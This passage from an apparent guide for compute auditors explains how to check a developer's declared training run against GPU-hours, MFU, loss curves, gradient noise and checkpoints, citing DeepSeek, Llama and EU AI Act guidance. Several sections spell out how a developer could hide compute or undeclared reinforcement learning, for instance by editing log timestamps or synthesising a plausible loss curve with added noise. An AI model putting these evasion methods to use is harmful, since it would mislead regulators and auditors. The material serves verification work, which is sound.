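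Some programs also count calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* quotes a formula from the Megatron-LM developers that uses 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the usual 6. The extra 2 FLOP are for a repeated forward calculation. A tracker that used this formula would show 53 percent for a run whose MFU is 40 percent.

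Using the wrong peak rate can cause a similar false alarm. The calculations here use the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second, which Shavit rounds to 10¹⁵. NVIDIA also advertises a figure twice as high for matrices in which half the values are zero. Ordinary training doesn't use such matrices, so an auditor who used the higher figure would calculate half the true MFU.

### The example run's unexplained hours

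At 40 percent MFU, the example run's 512 chips perform 2.03 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. One step needs 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 4,194,304 = 1.76 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so it takes 0.87 seconds. The 250,000 steps then take 60.4 hours, or about 30,900 GPU-hours. Suppose the logged step time is also 0.87 seconds, but the scheduler record shows that the run's two jobs held all 64 nodes for 84 hours in total. That is 64 × 8 × 84 = 43,008 GPU-hours, about 12,100 more than the steps needed.

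Some of this gap is normal. The following invented but plausible figures come to 5 percent of the training time:

| Cause | Assumption | GPU-hours | Where an auditor can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Two jobs, 15 minutes each | 256 | Between the job's start and the first log row |
| Checkpoint writing | 251 saves, 20 seconds each | 714 | Pauses at every 1,000th step |
| Evaluation | 50 tests, one minute each | 427 | Test scores in the log, with pauses around them |
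| Repeated steps | 400 steps after the crash | 49 | Step numbers that occur twice |
| Idle chips | 12 minutes between the crash and the job's end | 102 | Between the last log row and the job's end |
| Total | | 1,548 | |

After this allowance, about 10,500 GPU-hours remain, or 20.6 hours on the whole cluster. At the same utilization, that would be enough for about 85,000 more steps, a third of the declared training.

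The GPU-hour total alone would not have revealed the residual. Spread over all 43,008 GPU-hours, the declared computation implies an MFU of 28.8 percent, which is low but possible for a badly tuned run. The residual exists because the logged steps are too fast to fill the 84-hour job in the scheduler record. If the steps had taken 1.15 seconds each, the run would have been slow but would have filled all 84 hours.

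A 5 percent allowance is only a starting point, since the gap varies widely even among honestly reported runs. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports five small reinforcement learning jobs on H100s in which the allocated GPU time exceeded the time in logged steps by 1.5 to 2.2 percent in three jobs, 8 percent in another and 13 percent in the last. These jobs lasted only about four to six hours. The 13 percent gap was roughly 42 minutes, which would be less than 1 percent of an 84-hour job. Start-up and other fixed overheads take up little of a long run, so a 25 percent gap needs a better explanation in a long run than in a short one.

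Reserved but unused chips can produce a much larger gap. *SearchSkill* (2026), a paper on teaching models to use search tools, counts reserved GPU-hours. Its first fine-tuning stage took 0.44 hours on four H20 chips, or under 2 GPU-hours, but the paper lists 3 to 4. The higher figure would fit a job that reserved a whole eight-chip node and left half the chips idle. In the example run, the job used all eight chips of every node, so idle chips can't explain the gap.

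A developer might also attribute the missing hours to experiments, which can be true even of very large amounts of computation. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on a language model design, takes the duration of its runs from tracker records on a Slurm cluster. The runs in its main results used about 3,700 GPU-hours, while experiments it left out used about 7,000. But such experiments would normally be separate jobs with their own tracker runs. The example run's missing hours fall inside the jobs that the developer declared as pretraining, so the developer should be able to show what those jobs were doing. The later section on honest and suspicious discrepancies covers how to follow up such a residual.

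### Understating nodes, steps or model size

False declarations push the implied MFU in different directions. Suppose the example run really took 60.4 hours at 40 percent MFU and the developer misstated one or two of its settings:

| False declaration | True value | Implied MFU |
|---|---|---|
| 48 nodes | 64 nodes | 53% |
| 32 nodes | 64 nodes | 80% |
| 200,000 steps | 250,000 steps | 32% |
| 125,000 steps | 250,000 steps | 20% |
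| 3.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 20% |
| 32 nodes and 3.5 billion parameters | 64 nodes and 7 billion parameters | 40% |

Understating the number of nodes makes the chips seem faster than they were, and a large enough understatement implies an impossible speed. Understating the number of steps or the model's size makes the chips seem slower, which is harder to challenge because real runs can be slow for many reasons. For example, understating the steps by 20 percent gives an MFU of 32 percent, which an auditor might accept. Two false statements can also cancel out, as the last row shows. Checking the size of the checkpoint files would help in that case, since a model with 7 billion parameters can't fit into files half as large without a change of format.

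A developer who wanted to hide the 10,500 GPU-hours could declare 48 nodes instead of 64. Over 84 hours, 48 nodes would supply 32,256 GPU-hours, close to what the training and its overhead needed, and the average MFU would be a normal 38 percent. But the logged steps of 0.87 seconds would still fill only 60 of the 84 hours, and on 384 chips they would imply an MFU of 53 percent during those 60 hours. To remove the contradiction, the developer would have to alter the time stamps in the log as well as the list of nodes in the scheduler record.

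### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

The same arithmetic works on published figures. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion tokens, 37 billion active parameters and 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours for pretraining on 2,048 chips. For Llama 3.1 405B, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. *Profiling and optimization of multi-card GPU machine learning jobs* (2025) says Llama 3 was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. The calculation below assumes this figure applies to the 405B model.

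| Model | 6 × parameters × tokens | GPU-hours | Implied MFU over all hours | Reported MFU within steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.664 million | 34.6% | 38.9% or 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.65 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 30.84 million | 33.2% | 38% to 43% |

DeepSeek's figures agree closely. The simple rule gives 222 billion FLOP per token, while Zhao and colleagues give about 250 billion with attention included. Using their figure raises the implied MFU to 39.0 percent, close to the 38.9 percent they report. Their speed implies 2.667 million GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens, within 0.1 percent of the published total. Multiplying the speed by the step time gives 62.9 million tokens a step, or 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens. An auditor could look for that batch size in the configuration.

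This close agreement offers limited reassurance because DeepSeek probably calculated the total from the measured speed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and 14.8 × 180,000 is exactly 2,664,000. A total taken from the scheduler would normally be somewhat higher because it would include start-up, evaluation and idle time. The report does describe an unusually smooth run, with no rollbacks to an earlier checkpoint. Still, the published figures confirm one measured speed and don't show how long DeepSeek's scheduler allocated the chips. The total also excludes earlier research and test runs.

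Llama's published total of GPU-hours is higher than its reported speeds imply, which is ordinary. At 380 to 430 × 10¹² FLOP per second per chip, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 23.5 to 26.6 million GPU-hours, 4.2 to 7.3 million fewer than the published total. Each trillion tokens beyond that would account for 1.6 to 1.8 million of the extra hours, and interruptions, which a later section covers, account for some of the rest. The total may also include training after pretraining, because *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives it for the finished "Instruct" version. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap each cause explains. Meta also used different numbers of chips at different times, so an auditor would have to calculate the GPU-hours for each period and add them up.

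DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. An auditor who put all 671 billion into the formula would get an MFU of 628 percent. The auditor should ask for both the active count, which is used in the formula, and the total, which is used to check file size, and work out both from the configuration. Mixture-of-experts models can also run at a lower MFU than dense ones because the chips must send tokens to one another. In DeepSeek's training, up to 20 of each chip's processing units handled communication.

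The number format matters because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. DeepSeek did much of its training in FP8, an 8-bit format in which the H800's peak rate is about twice its 16-bit peak, but Zhao and colleagues calculate MFU against the 16-bit peak. Their 38.9 percent would be about 19 percent against the 8-bit peak, and an auditor unaware of this convention might conclude that half the GPU-hours were missing. An FP8 run could also exceed 60 percent of the 16-bit peak without any misreporting.

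The ratio between 16-bit and 32-bit peaks varies by chip. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses a 16-bit peak four times the 32-bit one for NVIDIA's L4, but the same value for both on AMD's MI210. Its 32-bit values also assume a software setting that lets the chip use faster, less precise arithmetic. The auditor therefore needs the number format and any such settings from the resolved configuration.

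A false statement about the number format could also free up GPU-hours. Suppose the example run's developer declared bfloat16 but trained in FP8 at 1.4 times the speed. The steps would take 43 hours instead of 60, leaving about 8,800 GPU-hours for something else. To hide this, the developer would have to log longer step times than the real ones. A timed test on the same cluster in the declared format would then match the false log, so the auditor would need other evidence of the format, such as the code or start-up messages.

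### How reinforcement learning changes the accounts

In pretraining, nearly all GPU-hours go into steps that update the weights. In reinforcement learning, generating and scoring answers also takes GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, describes four parts of the process. One generates answers, one runs other models to help judge them, one applies fixed scoring rules, and the last updates the weights. A calculation based on 6 FLOP per parameter per token would count only the last part as training.

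Generation also uses the chips inefficiently. Zhao and colleagues explain that when a model writes one token at a time, the chip's arithmetic units are often idle until data arrives from memory. A reinforcement learning job can therefore fully occupy its nodes and still have a very low implied MFU.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in the version published in Nature, describes the training of R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from DeepSeek-V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens before step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards. The paper reports that the run used 64 nodes of eight H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,376 GPU-hours, so each step took roughly 69 seconds on average.

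Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, the run would have trained on only 211 billion tokens. The updates would have needed 4.7 × 10²² FLOP, which implies an MFU of 13 percent. Including generation, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, would raise this to 17 percent. The true values must have been lower, because many answers were shorter. An implied MFU this far below 35 percent is a warning sign that a job's pretraining label may be wrong, although a badly configured pretraining run could also produce it.

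For R1 itself, *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same 512 chips and "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", plus 5,000 GPU-hours to create data for fine-tuning. Four full days would be 96 hours, 20 percent more than 80. The total cost in the Nature paper, reported in CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, fits 80 hours better. With 80 hours, R1-Zero, R1 and the data add up to 147,336 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,672 at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3. With 96 hours, the total would be about $311,000. The published cost is therefore probably the GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed price, so it can't serve as an independent billing record.

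R1's 80 hours of training and the production of its fine-tuning data took about 46,000 GPU-hours, or 1.7 percent of V3's pretraining total. Reinforcement learning on this scale would fit easily within a 5 percent allowance for overhead. Smaller jobs are even harder to find. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* reports five jobs that used between 8 and 18 GPU-hours each, while in the example run, changing the assumed MFU by one percentage point shifts the result by about 750 GPU-hours.

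The example run's residual is much larger than that. If we crudely assume that the GPU-hours needed for reinforcement learning are proportional to active parameters, repeating R1's 80-hour stage on a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 7,700 GPU-hours. The 10,500 unexplained GPU-hours exceed this, so the developer could have done a substantial amount of reinforcement learning, though the residual doesn't show that it did any.

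The auditor can learn more from the speed of individual stretches than from the total. In the first section's example of a false declaration, the last 5,000 steps were reinforcement learning. If these steps ran at 13 percent MFU with the same number of tokens, each would take 2.7 seconds instead of 0.87. They would use about 1,300 extra GPU-hours, which the overhead allowance could hide, but the step time would triple at step 245,000. An auditor who calculates throughput separately for every 1,000 steps would see the change, unless the developer had edited the time stamps. A failing network link or a change of sequence length can also slow a run, so the auditor should check whether other measures, such as tokens per step, changed at the same point.

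A developer could keep the step time steady by generating the attempts elsewhere. Some systems already use separate chips for part of the work. In three-chip jobs in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, two chips trained the model and the third only scored its output. If a developer generated attempts in another job and saved the best as text, the later training steps could run at the normal speed of pretraining, and the missing GPU-hours would be in the other job. *SearchSkill* reports that generating attempts and the reinforcement learning steps that used them accounted for most of its compute, while the two fine-tuning stages took only about 1.2 hours in total. An auditor who examined only the fine-tuning jobs would miss most of that compute.

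### The European Commission's two methods

The European Commission has made both estimates part of its guidance on the EU's AI Act, which attaches duties to models above certain amounts of training computation. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, the Commission released the final guidelines on 18 July 2025. The full text, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, lets developers choose between two approaches:

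- Hardware-based: C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak rate and U the average utilization
- Architecture-based: the number of passes through the model multiplied by the operations in each, or about 6 × parameters × tokens for some large dense language models

Developers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission set this margin partly because some developers must make their estimates before training ends. It wants all operations counted equally, whatever the number format.

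The choice of U alone can shift the estimate by as much as the whole margin. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its worked examples. With that value, the example run's 43,008 GPU-hours give 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, 74 percent more than the 4.4 × 10²² from the architecture-based method. The Commission's own example "Model H" has a similar problem. It has about 1 billion parameters and used 370,000 H100 GPU-hours, from which the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the architecture-based formula, that much computation would correspond to about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest token count among the other examples. The real utilization may have been far below 50 percent, or the hours may have included other work, such as running a larger model to guide the training.

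The guidelines also count different things from a scheduler. For models in the Act's "systemic risk" category, the total includes computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer later discarded. This would presumably cover the attempts in reinforcement learning. The total excludes evaluations, failed experiments, the training of separate reward models and calculations repeated to save memory. For other models, only computation that directly contributes to weight updates counts. All of these activities use GPU-hours, so an honest estimate under the guidelines can be well below the figure calculated from the scheduler record.

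The Commission's 30 percent margin is meant for deciding whether a model is above a threshold, and it is too wide for checking a claim of "pretraining only". In the example run, the margin equals about 9,300 GPU-hours, which is more than the rough estimate for an R1-style training stage. A developer could therefore leave out that stage and still report the run's computation within the margin.

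## Checking whether the configured learning rate and batch size fit the curves

An auditor can check the declared learning rate and batch size against the loss and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient), which result from the training itself. The declared values let the auditor partly predict the shape of both curves, and the curves should match that prediction if the values are true. The logged learning rate is little help because it usually comes straight from the configuration, and step times show only how fast the run went.

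### The starting loss and the expected shape

The easiest check uses the first row of the log. A model with random weights gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so with V tokens the correct one gets about 1/V. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

starting loss ≈ ln V

In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models with Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The loss of such a model should start near 11.76. For Pythia, whose embedding tables have 50,304 rows, it should start near 10.83. Real runs often start slightly higher because random outputs are not perfectly even. If the model's raw scores for the tokens have a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected loss rises by about half the square of that, or 0.125.

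A trained model would start at a loss of perhaps 2 or 3, so this check can expose a run that began from existing weights although the developer declared it as training from scratch. False alarms commonly arise because the first row averages the first 10 or 100 steps, during which the loss falls quickly, or because the program uses base-2 logarithms, which turns 11.76 into 16.97.

During warm-up, the initial rise of the learning rate, gradients are large and the loss is hard to predict, so an auditor should leave the first few thousand steps out of any fit. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) compared runs with 0, 100 and 500 warm-up steps, and the run with 500 made the fastest progress.

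After warm-up, the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Its later shape depends on the learning rate schedule, which may follow a cosine curve downwards from the start, or hold the rate constant for most of the run and then decay it. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), cosine schedules used to be standard, but large projects have recently adopted the constant rate with a later decay. The loss drops noticeably when the rate decays, and in Tissue and colleagues' runs the gradient norm fell too. The loss reacts with a delay, so an auditor shouldn't expect the loss and learning rate curves to turn at the same step.

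Other changes can also affect the loss curve. A larger batch reduces the jitter between steps and usually lowers the loss a little. Developers can have honest reasons to change the batch size, since *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) reports that varying it gives a lower loss than keeping it fixed, for the same amount of compute. New data can raise or lower the loss immediately, because some kinds of text are easier to predict. If a developer continues training after the learning rate has decayed, they normally have to raise it again, and the loss rises too before falling further. A bump like this in a supposedly single run suggests a second phase of training.

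### Two formulas for the loss curve

Tissue and colleagues describe the validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) at every step s with one formula:

- L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂
- S₁ = η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₛ
- S₂ = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ, where mᵢ = λ × mᵢ₋₁ + (ηᵢ₋₁ − ηᵢ)

Here ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i. S₁ is the area under the learning-rate curve, which roughly measures how far the weights have moved in total. S₂ is the area for annealing, or learning-rate decay, and it grows whenever the rate falls. The factor λ, which Tissue and colleagues set to 0.999, produces the delay. Each fall in the rate adds to S₂ over roughly 1,000 steps, eventually contributing 1,000 times its own size. The auditor calculates both areas from the schedule and fits the four constants L₀, A, α and C to the logged loss.

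In their main experiment, they trained a model with 594 million non-embedding parameters for 20,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once on a cosine schedule. The fit gave L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.550 and C = 0.411. They used these values to predict the loss over 60,000 steps on schedules outside the fit, with a mean error of about 0.2 percent, or 0.005 at a loss of 2.7. With new constants, the formula also fitted the published curves of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, although fitting a known curve is a weaker test than predicting an unseen one.

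Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, found that after a sudden cut in the rate, the loss settles more slowly than this formula predicts. They replaced its last term:

- L(t) = L₀ + A × (S₁(t) + S_W)^(−α) − D(t)
- D(t) = B × the sum, over every step k up to t, of (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) × Gₖ(t)
- Gₖ(t) = 1 − (C × ηₖ^(−γ) × Sₖ(t) + 1)^(−β)

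The step count t starts after warm-up, S_W is the sum of the learning rates during warm-up, and Sₖ(t) is the sum from step k to step t. B is a fitted constant here, not the batch size. Gₖ(t) rises from near 0 towards 1, so each cut in the learning rate takes effect gradually. Luo and colleagues fitted the formula's seven constants to three training curves for each model size, then predicted the curves for other schedules, including runs three times as long.

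Several later papers build on these formulas. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives a law that covers changes in both learning rate and batch size, but calls for large-scale tests on language models. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests that law on small models and improves its predictions by dividing the learning rate by the norm (overall size) of the weights, a ratio it calls the effective learning rate. *Puro-2B* (2026) makes the same substitution, for one group of weights, in Luo and colleagues' formula. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) reuses the annealing area, but with λ = 0.996, which shortens the delay from about 1,000 steps to 250. An auditor should therefore not assume that λ = 0.999 suits every run.

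| Law | Fitted on | Tested on | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue and colleagues | 594 million parameters, two runs of 20,000 steps | Unseen schedules, 60,000 steps | About 0.2% on average |
| Luo and colleagues | 25, 100 and 400 million parameters, three runs each | Unseen schedules, up to 72,000 steps | 0.0039, 0.0038 and 0.0053 on average |
| Tissue and colleagues' formula, as tested by Luo and colleagues | The same runs | The same schedules | 0.0047, 0.0068 and 0.0071 on average |
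| Functional law with effective learning rate, Liu and colleagues | 124 million parameters, four runs | Four runs on unseen schedules | 0.0133 (root mean square) |

### Fitting one stretch and predicting another

Suppose the example run's configuration specifies a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, a plateau until step 200,000 and a linear decay to zero at step 250,000. Tissue and colleagues used the same peak rate and about the same batch size, so their constants give a rough estimate of how large the effects should be. Warm-up steps count as if they had run at the peak rate, as in their paper.

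| Step | Learning rate | S₁ | S₂ | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 40 | 0 | 2.684 |
| 225,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 43.75 | 0.096 | 2.642 |
| 250,000 | 0 | 45 | 0.196 | 2.600 |
| 250,000, without any decay | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 50 | 0 | 2.678 |

The decay lowers the loss by 0.084, while another 50,000 steps at the peak rate would lower it by less than 0.007. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the loss itself would be lower and the drop probably larger, since Tissue and colleagues found that the drop grows with model size. The auditor should therefore fit new constants to the run under audit:

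1. Calculate S₁ and S₂ for every step from the declared schedule.
2. Average the logged training loss over blocks of 500 steps.
3. Fit the four constants to steps 5,000 to 225,000 and predict the loss for the last 25,000.
4. Compare the prediction with the log, and look for a gap that grows steadily.

The part of the run used for fitting must include some of the decay, because S₂ is zero on the plateau and the data there contain no information about C. On a cosine schedule the rate falls throughout, so the auditor could fit the first 60 percent of the run and predict the rest. The formula was designed for validation loss, but the example run has only 50 evaluations, so the training loss gives a much more detailed curve. The evaluations can then serve as a check, because they use the same text even when the training data change.

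Suppose the learning rate actually stopped falling at step 225,000 and stayed at 1 × 10⁻⁴. With the same constants, the final loss would be 2.639 instead of 2.600. As a working rule, an auditor could ask about any gap larger than 0.01 to 0.02, and this gap is 0.039. A much lower threshold could flag ordinary variation between runs. Luo and colleagues found a standard deviation of only about 0.001 when they repeated a small run with three random seeds, but Liu and colleagues found average gaps of 0.011 and 0.016 between runs that differed only in their initial weights or data order. The rule would miss smaller differences in the schedule. For example, if the rate had followed a cosine curve instead of a straight line from step 200,000 to 250,000, the loss would never have differed by more than about 0.009.

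Data changes can spoil the comparison. Bergsma and colleagues note that most developers now add special material, such as mathematics or code, late in training, when the learning rate also decays. The drop in loss then has two causes, and their effects can't be separated using the training loss alone.

### Comparing the run with smaller models

If a developer trained several sizes of a model with the same recipe, an auditor can compare their curves without fitting a formula. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled each curve like this:

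normalized loss at x = (loss at fraction x of training − L₀) ÷ (final loss − L₀)

L₀ is the loss that no amount of training would remove, estimated from the whole family of models. The experiments used models of about 10 to 80 million parameters, trained on images and chess games. After rescaling, the curves matched almost exactly. With a decaying learning rate, the differences between model sizes late in training were smaller than those between repeated runs of one size. Scaling the learning rate or the amount of data wrongly broke the match, even in a case where the final losses were virtually identical.

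Bergsma and colleagues obtained the same result for language models of 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters and simply divided each curve by its final loss. The match required the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter and the same value of a quantity τ:

τ = B ÷ (η × w × D)

B is the batch size in tokens, η is the peak learning rate, w is the weight decay (a setting that slightly shrinks the weights at each step) and D is the total number of tokens. In one run, a departure from the common curve revealed a numerical fault well before the loss visibly rose.

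An auditor could ask the developer to train a small comparison model. At the example run's 150 tokens per parameter, a model with 300 million parameters would need 45 billion tokens and about 0.2 percent of the run's computation, or less than 60 GPU-hours at the same utilization. The curves should match only if the recipe keeps τ constant, and many legitimate recipes don't. Meta's Llama 2 models, for example, differ in both τ and tokens per parameter, and their curves don't match. A mismatch is therefore suspicious only if the developer claims to have used a recipe that should produce a match.

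### Estimating the batch size from the noise

The logged training loss jitters because each step averages a different set of sequences. If the losses of single sequences have a standard deviation σ and the program draws the sequences independently, the average of B losses has a standard deviation of σ ÷ √B. With an invented σ of 0.3:

- for 1,024 sequences, 0.3 ÷ √1,024 = 0.0094
- for 512 sequences, 0.3 ÷ √512 = 0.0133

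The auditor takes 200 consecutive steps, subtracts a fitted straight line to remove the trend, and calculates the standard deviation of what remains. With n steps, this estimate has a relative error of about 1 ÷ √(2n), or 5 percent for 200 steps. Halving the batch size increases the noise by 41 percent, about eight times that error, so it would be clear. The implied batch size is (σ ÷ noise)², and squaring doubles the relative error to about 10 percent, so 200 steps can't distinguish a batch of 1,024 sequences from one of 950.

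The auditor has to measure σ separately, by loading a checkpoint from near the chosen steps, running it on 2,048 sequences of the declared data and calculating how much their losses vary. This takes about two-thirds of the computation of one training step and gives σ to within about 2 percent if the losses are roughly normally distributed. The test then compares three records, taking the noise from the log, σ from the checkpoint and data, and B from the configuration. The auditor should measure σ again for each part of the run, because it changes as the model improves and when the data or sequence length changes.

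Suppose the developer declared batches of 1,024 sequences but used 512 for all 250,000 steps. The run would have needed only half the declared computation, freeing about 15,400 GPU-hours for other work. The developer could hide this from the throughput check by doubling the logged step times, but the noise would still be 0.0133.

The test works only on raw losses for whole batches. Ordinary logging choices can produce badly wrong answers:

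| What the log contains | Noise | Implied batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the whole batch at every step | 0.0094 | 1,024 |
| Average of 10 steps | 0.0030 | 10,240 |
| Running average, 90% old value and 10% new | 0.0022 | 19,456 |
| Loss from one of 64 chip groups | 0.075 | 16 |
| Whole batch, with fixed shares of each data source | 0.0077 | 1,536 |

The last row assumes that a third of the variance in single-sequence losses comes from differences between sources. Fixing each source's share of the batch removes that part of the noise, so the auditor has to measure σ separately for each source. A running average is easy to recognise because neighbouring values are strongly correlated. But the average of two steps with 512 sequences each has the same noise as one step with 1,024, so the auditor also needs to read the logging code.

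### The gradient norm and the noise scale

The gradient norm gives another estimate of the batch size. A gradient computed from B sequences consists of the true gradient, which an unlimited batch would give, plus random noise that shrinks as B grows. On average:

squared norm = G² + N ÷ B

G is the norm of the true gradient, and N is the variance of single-sequence gradients, summed over all weights. N ÷ G², called the gradient noise scale, is the batch size at which noise and the true gradient contribute equally to the squared norm. The auditor can compute gradients from one checkpoint at two batch sizes, solve the two resulting equations for G² and N, and then compare the predicted norm for the declared batch size with the logged norm.

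How well this works depends on the noise scale. If the noise scale is 1,024 sequences, halving the batch from 1,024 to 512 raises the gradient norm by 22 percent. If it is 100 sequences, the norm rises by 4 percent, which would be hard to see. Many programs also cap the gradient norm, often at 1.0, as Tissue and colleagues and Luo and colleagues did. If the log records the norm after capping, the auditor can learn nothing about the batch size from steps that reached the cap.

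### Settings that leave nearly the same curve

A good fit to one run's loss curve supports the declared shape of the learning rate schedule but doesn't confirm the peak learning rate. If the developer declares twice the true rate at every step, both S₁ and S₂ double. The fit then makes A larger by a factor of 2^α and halves C, and the predicted curve stays the same. The seven-constant formula has the same weakness. To check the peak rate, the auditor needs either constants from another run of the same model on the same data at a known rate, or a replay from a checkpoint.

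Batch size and learning rate can also compensate for each other. In *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2026) trained models of 124 and 300 million parameters with different schedules that kept the same ratio of batch size to learning rate. The loss curves nearly coincided when plotted against the sum of the learning rates. Their theory implies that this ratio can be inferred from the loss under certain conditions, but the two settings can't be inferred separately. A run of 500,000 steps with half the batch size and half the learning rate would end at nearly the same loss as the example run, after the same number of tokens. The step count and the batch-noise test would still distinguish the two runs. Wang and colleagues used plain gradient descent, not Adam, so the exact trade-off may differ in ordinary runs. For AdamW, a version of Adam with weight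 decay, Bergsma and colleagues found similar curve shapes whenever τ was the same, whichever of the three settings they changed.

Different learning rates can also produce nearly the same loss curve if the size of the weights compensates. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of models with very different learning rates but controlled the weights so that the effective learning rate was the same at each step. In 26 comparisons, on models of up to 1 billion parameters, the median gap between the loss curves was 0.0025 and none exceeded 0.005. A false learning rate could therefore fit the loss if the developer had also changed the weight decay. The auditor can look for this by measuring the norm of the weights in each checkpoint. Some settings hardly affect the loss. When Tissue and colleagues varied how long Adam's average of squared gradients lasts, the curves almost coincided.

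There is also little evidence that these laws hold at the scale of the largest runs. Most of the predictions are for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and Luo and colleagues report lower accuracy at higher peak learning rates and over long runs. An unexplained gap is a reason to ask the developer about it, but the explanation may be that the law doesn't suit the model.

| False declaration | Effect on the curves | Can these tests expose it? |
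|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, when it began from trained weights | Loss starts at 2 or 3 instead of 11.76 | Yes |
| A full decay that never took place | Final loss about 0.08 too high | Yes, if the data stayed the same |
| Cosine decay, when it was linear | At most 0.009 | Probably not |
| Peak rate wrong by a constant factor | None that a fit to one run can detect | No |
| Batch of 1,024, when it was 512 | 41% more noise | Yes, from raw losses |
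| Batch overstated by 10% | About 5% more noise | Only with thousands of steps and a precise σ |
| False learning rate and weight decay with the same effective rate | Almost none | Not without the checkpoints |
| Same data throughout, when they changed during the decay | Mixed with the normal drop | Rarely |

The curves can help check the claim "pretraining only" only if the reinforcement learning took place within the declared run. If the last 5,000 steps were reinforcement learning, the real loss would no longer measure the average error on existing text and would be unlikely to continue the earlier curve. A developer could hide this by calculating a plausible ending from one of the published formulas and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0094. The false curve would pass every test in this section that uses only the log and the configuration.

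## Testing the checkpoints against the log

A developer can calculate a believable loss curve from a formula, but fabricating weights that match it is much harder, and an auditor can load the weights and measure their loss. The auditor can run the saved model on the next batch of data or measure how far the weights moved between two saves, and each test takes only minutes per checkpoint. A replay, in which the auditor repeats part of the training to see whether it leads to the recorded result, takes the most computation.

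### Running the next batch

A training program calculates the loss for each step before it updates the weights. The checkpoint from step 137,000 therefore holds the weights used to calculate the loss logged for step 137,001. The auditor loads these weights, rebuilds the batch declared for step 137,001, computes the average loss and compares it with the logged value. In the example run, that batch consists of sequences 140,288,001 to 140,289,024 in the declared data order.

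The test needs only the forward calculation:

2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 4,194,304 = 5.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

This is a third of the computation in a training step. One node of eight H100s would finish it in about 19 seconds at 40 percent utilization. Every checkpoint except the last has a next step, so the auditor could run 250 tests. Together they would take about 10 GPU-hours, plus an hour to read 3.5 terabytes of weights at one gigabyte a second.

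If the weights and the batch are both right, the two losses differ only because of rounding. As a working rule, they should agree within about 0.001, but the auditor can set a better tolerance by running one batch on two different arrangements of chips. If the noise in each batch's loss has a standard deviation of 0.0094, the invented figure from the previous section, the difference between two batches' losses has a standard deviation of 0.0133. The loss of a wrong batch would then fall within 0.001 of the logged value about 6 percent of the time, so the auditor should test several checkpoints.

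Xia and colleagues tried this kind of check on a 100-step fine-tuning run of a model with 7 billion parameters. They planted a false loss value at step 19, and their system rejected it after recomputing the loss.

Honest runs can fail the test for several ordinary reasons:

- The program numbers its steps from 0, so the auditor compares the wrong row.
- The log contains an average over several steps.
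- The program adds extra terms to the loss and logs the sum.
- The model uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.
- The auditor runs the model in a different number format from the original.
- The auditor rebuilds the wrong batch.

The order of the batches is easy to get wrong. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that with ordinary data-loading software, the order changes with the number of chip groups that share the work, so the auditor needs the original number of groups as well as the seed. If every checkpoint fails, the most likely cause is a mistake in the setup. If the checkpoints match up to some step and fail afterwards, the developer should explain what changed at that step.

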